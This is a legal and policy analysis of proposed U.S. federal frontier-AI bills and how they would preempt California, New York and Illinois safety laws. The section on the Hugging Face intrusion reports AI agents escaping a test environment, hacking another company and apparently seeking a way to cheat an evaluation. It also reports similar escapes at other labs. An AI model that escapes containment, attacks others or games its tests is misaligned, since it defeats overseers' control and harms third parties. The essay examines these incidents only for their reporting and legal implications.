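Section 3(f) of the July bill would let a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise but not lower the thresholds for compute, revenue and AI spending. The Under Secretary would have to review them at least every two years and publish a decision on whether "an increase is warranted". Any increase would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication and apply only to later obligations.

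There is a reasonable case for allowing the threshold to be raised. As chips get cheaper, more companies will use over 10^26 operations to train models that are no longer near the frontier, and a fixed threshold would burden those companies for little benefit. Developers may also accept the law more readily if extending it to smaller companies requires a vote in Congress.

But the criterion in section 3(f) could justify lowering a threshold as well as raising it. The Under Secretary would have to set each threshold to best cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude those that do not, taking account of better algorithms and hardware. Suppose that in 2028 dangerous models could be trained with only 3 × 10^25 operations. The criterion would then favour a lower threshold, but the Under Secretary would have no power to set one. Companies that trained these models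 would have no federal duties, though the July bill might still shield them from state duties.

It is uncertain whether the Under Secretary could reverse an increase. If one regulation raised the threshold to 10^27 and a later one lowered it to 5 × 10^26, the threshold would still be higher than the statute's, but a developer could argue that the power to "increase" it does not include reducing it from the current figure. A drafter who wants mistakes to be correctable should state that the power includes such reductions.

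The states leave the decision with their legislatures. California's Department of Technology must make yearly recommendations, which can propose broader or narrower definitions but must follow a federal definition where that is consistent with SB 53's purposes. The June draft was closer to this approach, since it would have required yearly federal recommendations on key definitions from 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Recommendations are slower than regulations, but they can at least identify a threshold that is too high.

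### What counts as a catastrophe

The four texts use the same size threshold for a catastrophe, but the July bill covers a wider range of causes. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to write software that shuts down hospitals and kills 60 people. Under the July bill, this counts because the model helped with a cyber weapon. Under the state texts, it doesn't count because the gang was in charge, and a cyberattack qualifies only if the model carried it out without meaningful human oversight.

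The July bill also replaces "expert-level" help with help that "is not publicly available". Advice to a would-be poisoner that is below expert level but appears nowhere in public would therefore meet only the federal test. The harder case is a model that gathers public facts into a patient, expert course on making a pathogen. All four texts exclude information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form, so a court would have to decide whether tailored teaching is more than the facts it contains.

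All four texts require the harm to come from a single incident. If a model helped a thousand unconnected hackers cause $5 million of damage each, the total would be $5 billion, but no single attack would reach the $1 billion threshold. The June draft had no single-incident requirement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Removing the requirement would cover accumulated harm, but it would also make the category much wider, since ordinary fraud with enough victims might then count as a catastrophe.

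The July bill, California's law and New York's all exclude lost equity value from property damage, so a fall in a company's share price after an AI incident would not count towards the $1 billion.

### The "acceptable" level of mitigation

The state laws let each developer decide how much risk to tolerate, provided it publishes its approach and follows it. The July bill would set a federal standard for very large developers. Their licensed assessors would judge whether they had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning safeguards good enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Assessors would have to consider the probability and size of both the benefits and the risk.

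Some balancing is unavoidable, because a rule that permitted no risk would forbid almost every frontier model. But nobody has good data for the calculation. Suppose two assessors agree that a model will bring $20 billion in benefits a year and that they should value each life at $10 million. One puts the yearly chance of a disaster that kills 100,000 people at 1 in 10,000, so the expected loss is $100 million and the model passes easily. The other puts the yearly chance of a disaster that kills a million people at 1 in 100, so the expected loss is $100 billion and the model fails. No such disaster has happened, so neither assessor can use past events to show that the other is wrong.

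They could also disagree about the benefits. The July bill does not specify whether a developer's profits count, or whether benefits are measured against a world without AI or one that already has a competitor's similar model. If the competitor's model already provides most of the same benefits, the second comparison gives a far smaller figure. The developer will usually know the most about the expected benefits and has a strong incentive to be optimistic about them.

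A more basic problem is that the standard compares total benefits with total risk. For the assessor who expects a loss of $100 million, a further safeguard that cost $10 million and halved that loss would be well worth buying. But the standard would not require it, because the model's benefits already exceed its risk by 200 to 1. The more useful a model is, the more danger its developer could leave in place. Congress could avoid this by also requiring any safeguard whose expected reduction in harm exceeds its cost, although assessors would still disagree about the probabilities.

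The Under Secretary could narrow these disputes by setting minimum requirements for assessments, but could not change the definition. Assessors could lose their licences if models they had verified turned out to fall short. This would give them a reason to be strict, which might offset the temptation to please the developers who pay them. The bill would penalise developers for withholding information or failing to respond to an assessment, but not simply for falling below the acceptable level, although regulations could require corrective action.

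The Secretary of Commerce's emergency powers rest on a different test, which does not consider a model's benefits. The Secretary could restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material chance of harm, so the Secretary could call a risk "present" even if the harm was likely to be years away. A developer would argue that this reading makes the word "imminent" meaningless. Congress could settle the point by requiring that the harm itself be imminent.

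### Was the Hugging Face intrusion reportable?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reports that they were apparently looking for information to help them cheat on an internal evaluation. About 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without naming the source. According to the public broadcaster KQED, OpenAI disclosed days later that its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, were responsible.

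Only California's law was in force at the time. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The Institute for Law & AI is less certain, and says it is "far from clear" whether the hack was reportable under the three state laws. Assuming the models involved passed 10^26 operations, the answer depends on which kind of incident a developer or regulator considers.

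The incident does not fit the category of theft of model weights. Under the July bill, a developer reports only incidents that concern its own frontier models, and nobody has reported that the agents took or altered the weights of an OpenAI model. The incident also does not fit the category of harm from a catastrophic risk. An unsupervised cyberattack is one of the listed causes, but the public accounts mention no deaths and no damage near $1 billion.

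The laws differ most on loss of control. Agents that leave their test environment and attack another company are out of control in any ordinary sense, but the three states' laws also require the loss of control to cause death or bodily injury. The July bill has no such condition, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the intrusion within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that its models had caused it. The bill does not define "loss of control", so OpenAI could have argued that it was still able to shut the agents down, but that argument seems weak given that the agents had already broken into another company.

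Under state law, deception by a model is the only plausible trigger for a report, and the wording is the same in all four texts. A developer must report when a model uses deceptive techniques against the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Developers do not have to report this behaviour when it occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

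The exception does not necessarily apply just because the agents were in an evaluation. The evaluation tested cybersecurity skills, so its designers wanted to see the models attack computers. Unless they also wanted to see the models deceive OpenAI or escape its controls, the test was not designed to elicit "such behavior", in the July bill's phrase. OpenAI could argue that a hacking test naturally invites a model to get around barriers, but the better reading is that the exception covers getting around barriers that were part of the test, not the controls that contained it.

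Even without the exception, a regulator would have to show that the agents used deception. Exploiting a security flaw subverts a control, but it is not necessarily deceptive, and talking on a message board is not deceptive unless the agents were hiding it from OpenAI. The regulator would also have to show increased catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents cooperating in an attack that no human ordered is good evidence of a dangerous capability, but OpenAI could point out that nothing they did came close to killing 50 people. Snow's conclusion is therefore defensible, but it is one official's reading and no court has tested it.

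California learned of the intrusion only because the companies chose to disclose it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later, and that none of these events triggered SB 53. OpenAI has since publicly asked California for a tougher law. The Institute for Law & AI argues that reporting duties help close the gap between what governments and companies know about AI. Reports of harmless escapes can serve that purpose as well as reports of harmful ones.

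Simply deleting the injury condition, as the July bill does, makes the definition too broad. A coding agent that ignores an instruction and deletes the wrong file is, in a small way, out of its developer's control, and a developer with millions of users might have to report thousands of such events. Congress or the states could define loss of control as a model acting without permission on computers outside its test environment, or continuing to act after its developer tries to stop it. The first part of that definition would cover the Hugging Face intrusion, and neither part would cover the deleted file.

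## Writing the preemption clause

After drafters decide which models and harms a federal law covers, they have to write the clause that settles what happens to state laws on the same subject. Members of Congress have proposed four forms of that clause for AI since spring 2025: a moratorium, a ceiling over all AI development, a ceiling limited to named subjects, and a floor.

### The 2025 moratorium

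In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems for ten years, without putting any federal safety rules in their place. The moratorium covered far more than frontier models, since automated decision systems include software that screens job applicants or scores loans. The Senate's version made the moratorium a condition of federal broadband money, so a state could have kept its AI laws by turning the money down. On 1 July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill, as Broadband Breakfast reports.

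The vote suggests that preemption with nothing in return has very little support in the Senate. It is weaker evidence about preemption paired with federal safety duties, because the budget bill did not include such duties.

A ban on enforcement leaves the state law in place, so a state could start enforcing it again without a new vote once the ten years ended. A drafter who uses this form should specify whether the state may then punish a company for what it did during the ban.

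The White House asked for something narrower in its March 2026 framework. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House did not seek across-the-board preemption and told Congress not to preempt generally applicable child-protection laws, including those on AI-generated sexual abuse material. Texas's ban on developing AI to produce such material might not count as generally applicable, because it applies only to AI.

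### The June draft's three-year ceiling

The June draft would have barred states from enacting or enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models (Public Citizen, *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*, 2026). The bar would have lasted three years. In exchange, the draft would have forced the most powerful developers "to open up their models" (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026).

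For frontier safety, the draft's preemption clause was a ceiling, because federal rules on transparency, incident reports and audits would have replaced the state ones. For every other aspect of AI development, such as training on copyrighted books, it was a moratorium on state rules. Sacha Haworth, who runs the advocacy group Tech Oversight Project, complained that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Bullock called the draft the best federal frontier framework yet proposed, but thought its preemption was so broad that it would do more harm than good as written.

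The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, which quotes Haworth, reported that the draft would not override Illinois's SB 315 and similar laws. That is hard to reconcile with the draft's wording. SB 315 applies to companies because they train very large models, and much of it concerns how they assess and secure those models before release. Illinois could have argued that requiring a report on release day regulates release rather than development, but it could hardly have made that argument about requiring a safety framework that governs a model still in training.

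DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the federal duties in sections 111 and 112 were also temporary and would have expired after three years. Until then, the federal government would have supervised developers alone, and afterward the states would have taken over again unless Congress acted. An expiry date makes Congress revisit a law about a fast-changing technology, but it also gives whichever side prefers what follows expiry a reason to block renewal. The three-year limit fits poorly with the sponsors' case for the draft. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Obernolte and Trahan wrote that the framework had to be "durable enough to survive changes in Congress".

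### Section 9 of the July bill

Seven weeks later the sponsors replaced the bar on development laws with one limited to three subjects. This won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had warned the June clause would stop states from passing even light rules on transparency and evaluation. *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes the new clause as covering only the catastrophic-risk issues that the federal framework addresses.

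Section 9(a) of the July bill defines the covered subjects as risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Section 9(b) forbids states to "adopt or enforce" any law that imposes "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in those subjects. Section 9(c) lists powers the states keep, such as protecting minors. The bill does not let any federal official grant a state a waiver.

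The clause is much narrower than the one in the June draft, but its wording doesn't make clear whether it preempts the laws it was meant to preempt. In several places, it would also remove a state duty without a federal duty to replace it.

### What "new" means

Section 9(b) gives no date for deciding which obligations are new, and a court could read the word in at least three ways.

It could mean obligations that a state adopts after the federal law passes. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 would then survive, and the bar would apply only to later state laws. It could instead mean obligations that go beyond the federal ones, so a state could keep duties that match the federal law but not add to them. Or it could mean any obligation that a state created specifically for AI developers, as opposed to older duties that apply to everyone. All three state laws would then be preempted.

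The first reading is closest to the ordinary meaning of the word. The ban on enforcing as well as adopting laws is consistent with it, because even a ban limited to future laws would need to cover enforcement in case a state passed a law in defiance of the ban and then tried to apply it. The best evidence for the third reading is outside the bill, in a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan that describes the clause as aimed at "closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and names all three. A judge might give that some weight, but a summary from a sponsor's office is poor evidence of what the rest of Congress thought it was voting for.

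The dispute would be harder in Illinois, where the governor signed SB 315 in July 2026 but the audit duty does not begin until January 2028. If Congress passed the July bill in 2027, Illinois could argue that the duty was already law, and a developer could reply that it had not yet begun. New York has a similar problem, because regulations that its new office writes in 2028 might count as new even if the RAISE Act does not.

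Congress can easily make clear whether a preemption clause covers existing state laws. The federal statute on medical devices forbids states to "establish or continue in effect" certain requirements, which plainly covers existing laws as well as future ones. If Congress wanted to spare existing laws, it could preempt only those adopted on or after a given date, as California's legislature did when it overrode local rules in SB 53.

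### Which developers and which rules

The federal duties in the July bill bind only frontier developers, but section 9(d) defines an "artificial intelligence developer" as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model of any size. On its own, this definition would exempt thousands of companies from state duties without imposing federal ones.

The definition of catastrophic risk probably prevents most of that. Section 9(a) limits the transparency and auditing subjects to catastrophic risks, which the bill defines as arising from a frontier developer's frontier model. A state law requiring the maker of a small model to publish its safety tests would therefore not be preempted. A developer could object that section 9(a) repeatedly refers to "an AI model", although the drafters wrote "a frontier model" elsewhere. The definition should still prevail, since it applies to the whole bill, but companies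 could litigate over the careless wording.

Incident reporting is different because its provision does not mention catastrophic risk. Section 9(a)(3)(A) covers reports to a state about "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", including the "material failure of a safety mitigation". The July bill would seem to bar a state from requiring companies that make diagnostic software for hospitals to report when a safety check failed and the software recommended a dangerous dose, although no federal duty in the bill would cover those companies. The subject's heading refers to "frontier AI", and a court might use it to narrow the text, but courts do not usually let a heading override clear words. The incident reporting provision is the firmest basis in the text for ARI's fear that the clause could reach laws protecting patients and consumers.

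Preemption could also leave gaps in the rules for companies that do train frontier models. Birch, the invented retail group, is a large developer under the three state laws but not under the July bill. If section 9(b) displaced the state laws, Birch would no longer have to publish a safety framework, or hire an auditor when that requirement begins in 2028. It would still have to publish a report on each new model and report incidents.

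The auditing subject also covers licensing, which few people would call auditing. Section 9(a)(2)(C) includes any requirement that a developer obtain "certification, attestation, registration, accreditation, or other approval" in connection with developing or releasing a model, if the requirement relates to catastrophic risk. A state therefore could not require such a licence before release. The July bill doesn't create a federal licence either, only an emergency power to suspend a model. The clause thus removes a state power without giving the federal government an equivalent one, contrary to the claim from Trahan's office.

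Yet the clause does not seem to preempt some stricter state rules. Suppose a state ordered developers to keep the weights of their most dangerous models on computers with no internet connection. The order requires no disclosure, outside audit or incident report, so it falls outside the three preempted subjects. The state would have trouble enforcing it, though, because section 9(a)(2)(C) also covers compliance checks by anyone other than the developer. A developer would also argue that the rule obstructs the federal scheme. It would be odd for Congress to bar a state from asking what a company's safety policy is while leaving it some room to dictate the policy. If the sponsors want to stop states from setting safety standards, they should list safety standards as a fourth subject. Otherwise, they should let states check whether developers comply with state standards.

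The bill's threshold for catastrophic harm also produces an odd result. A state could require audits for models that might kill up to 50 people, because the bill does not count disasters that small as catastrophic, but on the natural reading of section 9 it could not require them for models that might kill 500. In practice both audits would examine the same safeguards, so a developer would probably challenge an audit for the smaller harm as a disguised audit for the larger one.

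### The gap in time

Section 9 has no start date, so it would apply as soon as the president signed the bill, but most of the federal duties would begin later. The table assumes that the July bill became law on 1 March 2027, that section 9 displaced the existing state laws, and that the developer was already large enough for every listed duty to apply.

| Duty | State laws that would have required it | When the July bill would require it |
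|---|---|---|
| Report on each new model | California, New York and Illinois | 1 March 2027 |
| Report of a critical safety incident | California, New York and Illinois | Once Commerce opens a reporting channel, due by 28 August 2027 |
| Published safety framework | California and New York now; Illinois from January 2028 | 1 March 2028 |
| Yearly compliance audit | Illinois from January 2028 | 1 March 2028 |
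| Assessment by a licensed organization | None | A year after Commerce licenses the first organization with room for clients |

The gap in incident reporting is the most serious. For up to six months, or longer if Commerce missed its deadline, a developer whose model weights had been stolen would not have to tell any state and would have no federal channel for reporting the theft. Section 4(h)(2) would still require developers to tell law enforcement within 24 hours of discovering an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Many incidents that matter for safety, including a repeat of the Hugging Face intrusion, would not meet that test.

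Frameworks would lose their legal force for a year. A developer that had promised to run a test before release could skip it, and neither California nor New York could seek a penalty under its frontier law. The developer would probably leave its framework online, since removing it would look bad, but the framework would be voluntary, as frameworks were before SB 53.

Congress could let each state duty continue until the matching federal duty takes effect, roughly as the vehicle-safety statute does. Developers can argue that preemption should start immediately, because otherwise they would have to comply with state laws while preparing for federal ones. That burden is small for a company that already complies with the state laws.

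### Preemption without an end date

The July bill sets no time limit on its preemption, which would last until Congress repealed it. Some accounts, including Keith's report of Doug Fiefia's criticism at the December panel, mistakenly apply the June draft's three-year limit to the July bill.

The preemption could also outlast the federal duties. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July 2026 commentary from the Canary Institute, points out that nothing in the bill makes one depend on the other. If a court struck down the federal transparency duties under the First Amendment, the bar on state law might remain in force. When part of a statute is invalid, courts usually keep whatever can work by itself, unless they conclude that Congress would not have wanted the rest without it. A judge could well conclude that here, since Congress would hardly want to displace the states' rules and leave none in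 place. But a developer would argue the opposite, and the states could not enforce their laws with confidence until a court had decided.

The usual severability clause would make this worse, because courts applying it would save as much of the statute as they can, including the preemption. The bill instead needs a sentence that restores state authority over any subject where the federal duty is struck down.

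### How courts have read similar clauses

Congress could avoid some of this uncertainty by using words that courts have already interpreted. One common formula bars state requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones.

The medical-device statute bars states from imposing safety requirements beyond the federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued under New York law after a balloon catheter burst in his artery during surgery. The Food and Drug Administration had approved the catheter after its most demanding kind of review. The Supreme Court held that the statute barred his claims because they would have imposed such requirements. It added that states may still provide a remedy when a company breaks the federal requirements, because the state duty then parallels the federal one.

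The pesticide statute uses similar wording, but only for labels and packaging. In *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), Texas peanut farmers said that a weedkiller had ruined their crops. The Court let them pursue claims that the product was badly designed or tested, because those claims had nothing to do with the label. It also held that a state labelling rule survives if it is equivalent to the federal rule, even if the state adds its own remedy, such as damages. In January 2026 the Court agreed to hear *Monsanto v. Durnell*, about whether a jury may require a cancer warning under the same statute when federal regulators have not. That decision could affect how far anyone borrowing the pesticide wording can rely on *Bates*.

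Applied to frontier AI, this formula would let California keep a framework duty that matched the federal one and seek its own penalties for breaches, but not require the framework to cover an extra topic. Several enforcers could then hold developers to the same standard. Drafters may not expect the formula to affect injury lawsuits, but *Riegel* treated the duties that courts apply in them as state "requirements", so copying the words without protecting those lawsuits could bar some of them.

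Congress used a broader formula in the airline statute, displacing state laws "related to" a subject. *Gobeille v. Liberty Mutual* (2016) is a closer comparison for AI because it concerned a reporting duty. Vermont required health insurers and employers' health plans to send records of medical claims to a state database. Federal law displaces state laws that "relate to" employee benefit plans, and the Court held that Vermont could not demand the records from an employer that insured its own workers. The Court reasoned that reporting was central to the federal scheme and that fifty states could each require something different. The employer did not have to show that the states' demands already conflicted or that Vermont's had cost it much.

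Under a "related to" clause, a developer could defeat SB 53 without proving that the state laws conflict, and they hardly conflict at present. Section 9(b) avoids the phrase, but versions of it appear in the definitions of the subjects. The auditing definition, for example, covers outside checks on any requirement that "relates to the mitigation of catastrophic risks". Many ordinary safety measures mitigate those risks to some extent. A rule that outside experts must test whether a large model refuses to help poisoners protects individual victims, but it also makes a mass poisoning less likely.

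Congress could fix most of these problems with a clause along these lines:

> While a duty under section 4 or 5 is in effect and applies to a frontier developer, no State may establish or continue in effect, for that developer, a requirement that governs the same matter and differs from that duty.

This clause would cover existing state laws, so nobody would have to decide which laws count as "new". A state duty would end only when its federal replacement began, and would revive if a court struck the replacement down. Birch would still have to publish a framework under state law, because no federal framework duty would apply to it. The clause compares individual duties because comparing whole subjects would end Birch's state framework duty without a federal one to replace it. Birch would owe a federal report on each new model, and section 9 counts both the report and the framework as "risk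 transparency".

Sponsors who want a single national rule may find this clause too generous to the states. Companies in lower federal tiers would still face state duties, and a state could still require a licence because no federal duty covers licensing. If Congress wanted to bar state licences, it could name them in the clause, but it would then have to defend that choice openly instead of placing it in a definition of auditing.

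### A floor and who measures it

Trahan's November outline would replace the bar in section 9(b) with what it calls "floor preemption". The bill would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would also require more incident reporting and add disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement. Each addition would raise the floor, so more existing state provisions would fall below it.

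The two descriptions differ on whether a state law exactly as strict as the federal one would survive. In Politico's account it would, because the bill would displace only less stringent state laws. In Broadband Breakfast's, only more protective laws would clearly survive. Equally strict laws could be common, because Congress and the states have copied one another's text, so the final bill should cover them expressly.

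It is also unclear whether a court should compare the statutes as a whole or provision by provision. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident and the July bill gives them 72 hours, so California's deadline is weaker. But SB 53 lets whistleblowers sue, and the July bill has no whistleblower protection. A court comparing the statutes as a whole would have to decide whether the right to sue makes up for a deadline that is twelve days longer. If it compared them provision by provision, the July bill would preempt California's reporting deadline but not its whistleblower rules.

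Even a single state provision can be stricter than its federal counterpart for one company and weaker for another. Birch would face only Illinois's audit, while Alder, the invented start-up, would face only the federal one. For an established AI company covered by both laws, the federal audit would probably be stricter, because the July bill gives auditors access to a developer's staff and systems as well as its documents.

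Penalties are just as hard to rank. New York can seek $3 million for a repeat violation, compared with $1 million under the July bill. But the bill, unlike New York's law, expressly counts each day as a separate violation, so a 30-day breach could cost a company $30 million.

People will sometimes disagree about which rule protects the public. A state might order developers to publish full descriptions of their safeguards, with no redactions for security. Both researchers and attackers could then use the descriptions to find weaknesses. The state and a federal official who forbade publication could each honestly claim to be more protective.

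If Congress left these disputes to the courts, judges in different circuits might disagree, and a developer could delay compliance for years by suing. A federal official would settle them faster. The natural choice is the Under Secretary for AI Security, but under the July bill the Secretary of Commerce appoints that official without a Senate vote. An administration that opposed state AI laws could have the official rule that few of them were protective enough. Congress could reduce this risk by limiting what the official may decide, as it limited the consumer bureau in the law on home purchases.

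A better default would be to let a state law stand until a company proves in court that a particular provision is weaker for that company than the federal rule. That favours the states in close cases, which fits the purpose of a federal floor. Congress should also explicitly protect stricter state laws from implied preemption. Otherwise a developer could concede that a state rule was more protective and still argue, as Honda did successfully in *Geier*, that the rule obstructed the federal scheme.

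Displacing weaker state laws may do more harm than good. A company that meets a 72-hour federal deadline also meets a 15-day state one, so the weaker law requires little more than sending a second copy of the report. Displacing that law would remove California's right to the copy, although the July bill would let state attorneys general ask to receive the federal reports. Displacement would also give California a reason to shorten its deadline to 71 hours just to keep its law in force. An ordinary federal floor avoids these problems because it leaves weaker state laws in place.

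Companies object to a floor mainly because it does not produce a single standard. Matt Schruers told the December panel that states could even adopt different definitions of AI products, which would leave developers unsure which laws covered them. A floor would not prevent that. It would guarantee a minimum everywhere, but a national company would still have to meet the rules of the most demanding state.

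### Three state rules under each form

The table shows what would probably happen to three state rules under each of the four texts, had Congress enacted it on 1 March 2027. The rules are California's existing duty to publish and follow a safety framework, Illinois's yearly audit requirement from 2028, and a hypothetical 2029 law under which no company could release a frontier model in a state without that state's licence. The moratorium column uses the House version, and the floor column relies on press descriptions of the November outline.

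| State rule | 2025 moratorium | June draft | July bill | November outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's framework duty | Unenforceable until March 2037 | Probably unenforceable until March 2030 | Falls at once if "new" covers existing laws; otherwise survives | Survives where stricter than the federal duty; uncertain where equal |
| Illinois's audit | Unenforceable until March 2037 | Probably unenforceable until March 2030 | Same as the framework duty, with a further dispute because audits start in 2028 | Survives for companies with no federal audit; otherwise depends on the comparison |
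| A state licence in 2029 | Unenforceable until March 2037 | Probably barred until March 2030 | Barred with no end date | Probably survives, because there is no federal licence to compare it with |

The July bill is much narrower than the moratorium, but it restricts the licence more severely because its bar never expires. It is also the only one of the four texts in which a single word determines whether the framework duty survives intact or ends on the first day.

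State bills often combine several kinds of duty, and a preemption clause could void some while leaving others in force. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his Utah bill in 2027, and Broadband Breakfast asks whether section 9(b) would void it. The section would void the requirements that developers publish safety plans and report incidents involving frontier models, because the Utah law would come after the federal one and so be new on any reading. The child protection plan for chatbots should survive under the exception for minors. The whistleblowers' right to sue should also survive, since section 9 covers what developers disclose and report, not how they treat employees who disclose or report.

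Under the November outline, the whistleblower provision would also survive unless the new text adds an equally strong federal one. A 72-hour federal deadline would replace Utah's 15-day reporting deadline. The outcome for the safety plan would depend on the company, because Utah's main duties, like California's, begin at $500 million in annual revenue. The Utah plan would be stricter than federal law for Birch, but it might be weaker for an established AI company once Commerce had set its minimum requirements for frameworks.

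## What the states keep: general law, liability and shared enforcement

The July bill bars states from imposing new obligations on risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Section 9(c) protects four kinds of state law: generally applicable laws, rules for those who deploy or use AI, laws protecting minors, and rules on a state government's own purchase and use of AI. Other sections give state attorneys general a part in enforcing the federal rules, shield some safety assessors from lawsuits, and leave unclear whether injured people could still sue developers under state law.

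### The savings list

A state law needs the savings list only if the bar would otherwise displace it. A law against chatbots posing as doctors is outside the three subjects, so it would survive whether or not the list included it. A list of exceptions shouldn't add to the subjects named in section 9(b), though a developer might argue that the list is complete and that Congress meant to displace everything else.

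The list begins "Nothing in this section", so it limits only section 9. A developer could still argue that a listed law obstructs the federal scheme in the rest of the bill. Congress could close that gap by writing "Nothing in this Act" instead.

The first item protects generally applicable laws that "do not target" AI developers. The Institute for Law & AI says experts agree on little about what "generally applicable" means, except that such a law does not single out AI. California's SB 53 would probably fail that test, but the state's existing consumer protection, privacy and civil rights laws should pass. The California Attorney General says AI companies must also obey those laws.

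Some laws would be harder to classify as general or specific to AI. Suppose a state required every company that spends over $1 billion a year on computing to report security breaches. The law would not mention AI, but it would apply to few companies outside the industry, so a judge might find that it targeted AI developers. Or suppose a state amended its product liability statute to make clear that AI counts as a product. The amendment would name AI, but only to put it under the same rules as other products.

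The exception for minors is the strongest of the four, because it applies even if a law burdens model development. A state could require developers to report every failure of a safety filter that exposed a child to sexual content, even though the incident-reporting part of the bar would otherwise prohibit this. The exception covers only laws "specifically relating to the protection of minors", so a court would probably reject a law that protected everyone equally, such as one requiring safety frameworks "to protect children from pandemics".

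The procurement exception would let California refuse to buy a model unless its developer had published a framework and hired an auditor. States could therefore set some conditions on their purchases that they could no longer impose by regulation. The Supreme Court limited this tactic in *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986). Wisconsin had refused to buy from companies that repeatedly broke federal labour law, and the Court held that federal law preempted the policy because the state was using its purchases to punish them. California would have a better case under an express exception, but a condition that covered models it was not buying would invite the same objection. The exception also refers only to use by "State governments", so it may not protect rules for county hospitals or school districts.

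### Companies that both build and deploy models

The exception for deployers is the hardest to apply, because the largest AI companies run their own models. The bill's definition of a developer excludes a company only if it is "solely a deployer" of a model. OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT, so it would be a developer even when acting as a deployer.

Suppose a state required any company that offers a chatbot to the public to have outside experts check whether the chatbot helps people make biological weapons. A bank that licensed its chatbot from another company would be solely a deployer and would have to comply. OpenAI would not have to, even though it knows far more about its model than the bank knows about its chatbot, because the bar on state auditing requirements would apply. The deployer exception would not lift that bar, since it does not cover rules that impose substantive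 obligations on developers "with respect to model development, training, evaluation, or release", and an outside check is an evaluation.

The phrase "with respect to" may make the problem worse. In *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC, et al* (2026), a trucking case, the U.S. Supreme Court took it to mean "concerns". If courts read it as broadly here, many rules about deployment would also concern evaluation or release. But Justice Kavanaugh called the phrase "somewhat elastic" in his concurrence, so a court could still choose a narrower meaning.

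The bank could even escape the state's rule, without taking on any federal duties, by slightly fine-tuning its chatbot. The bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who "trains" or "owns" a model, and fine-tuning is a form of training.

Broadband Breakfast asks whether the exceptions for privacy and civil rights laws would hold if courts read "developer" broadly. Most of those laws should survive because they fall outside the three subjects, as a ban on discriminatory lending does. Reporting duties are less secure. A data-breach law that applied to every business would be generally applicable, but a reporting law specific to chatbots would depend on the deployer exception. A company that built its own chatbot could argue that the exception did not cover it.

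Congress could fix this by treating a company as a deployer to the extent that it deploys a model, even one it built itself. A rule about running a chatbot would then apply equally to OpenAI and the bank.

### How lawsuits regulate companies

People injured by a product can usually sue its maker for negligence under state law. They must show that the maker owed them reasonable care, failed to take it, and thereby caused their injury. One common way to judge reasonable care is to compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose a $2 million test would reduce the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by one percentage point. That would prevent an expected $10 million of harm a year, so a developer that skipped the test would look negligent.

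Negligence law could therefore require more than the July bill, under which an assessor could approve a very useful model without that test.

The lawsuits over Roundup, Monsanto's weedkiller, show how strongly liability can affect a company. A Missouri jury awarded $1.25 million to John Durnell, who developed cancer after using Roundup for about 20 years, because the label carried no cancer warning. According to The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026), a proposed class-action settlement over Roundup would cost $7.25 billion. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) never required a cancer warning, but Monsanto stopped using glyphosate, the disputed ingredient, in Roundup for home gardens. Its parent company, Bayer, said the change was made to manage litigation risk.

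Lawsuits are a weaker check on catastrophes because they usually begin after the harm, and a disaster that killed 100,000 people could produce claims far beyond what a developer could pay. Lawsuits would still matter under the July bill because it lets the developer make the initial decision to release a risky model, as Americans for Responsible Innovation complains.

### When federal safety law displaces a lawsuit

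If a federal statute does not expressly bar a lawsuit, the outcome often depends on why the federal rule gave the company a choice. In *Geier*, the airbag claim failed because regulators wanted a mix of safety devices. In *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America* (2011), federal rules let carmakers fit either a lap belt or a lap-and-shoulder belt in certain rear seats, and a family sued Mazda after a passenger wearing only a lap belt died in a crash. The Court let the claim proceed because preserving that choice was not an important federal objective. Regulators had allowed lap belts mainly because they thought requiring lap-and-shoulder belts in those seats would not be cost-effective.

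The outcome also depends on whether the company could have been safer without breaking federal law. In *Wyeth*, a musician lost her forearm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug, and she sued because the label did not warn strongly enough against that method of injection. The Court let her verdict stand because the drug statute had no express preemption clause for such claims and the maker could have strengthened its warning without waiting for federal approval. In *Riegel*, the catheter case, the Court ruled for the manufacturer because the medical-device statute has an express preemption clause.

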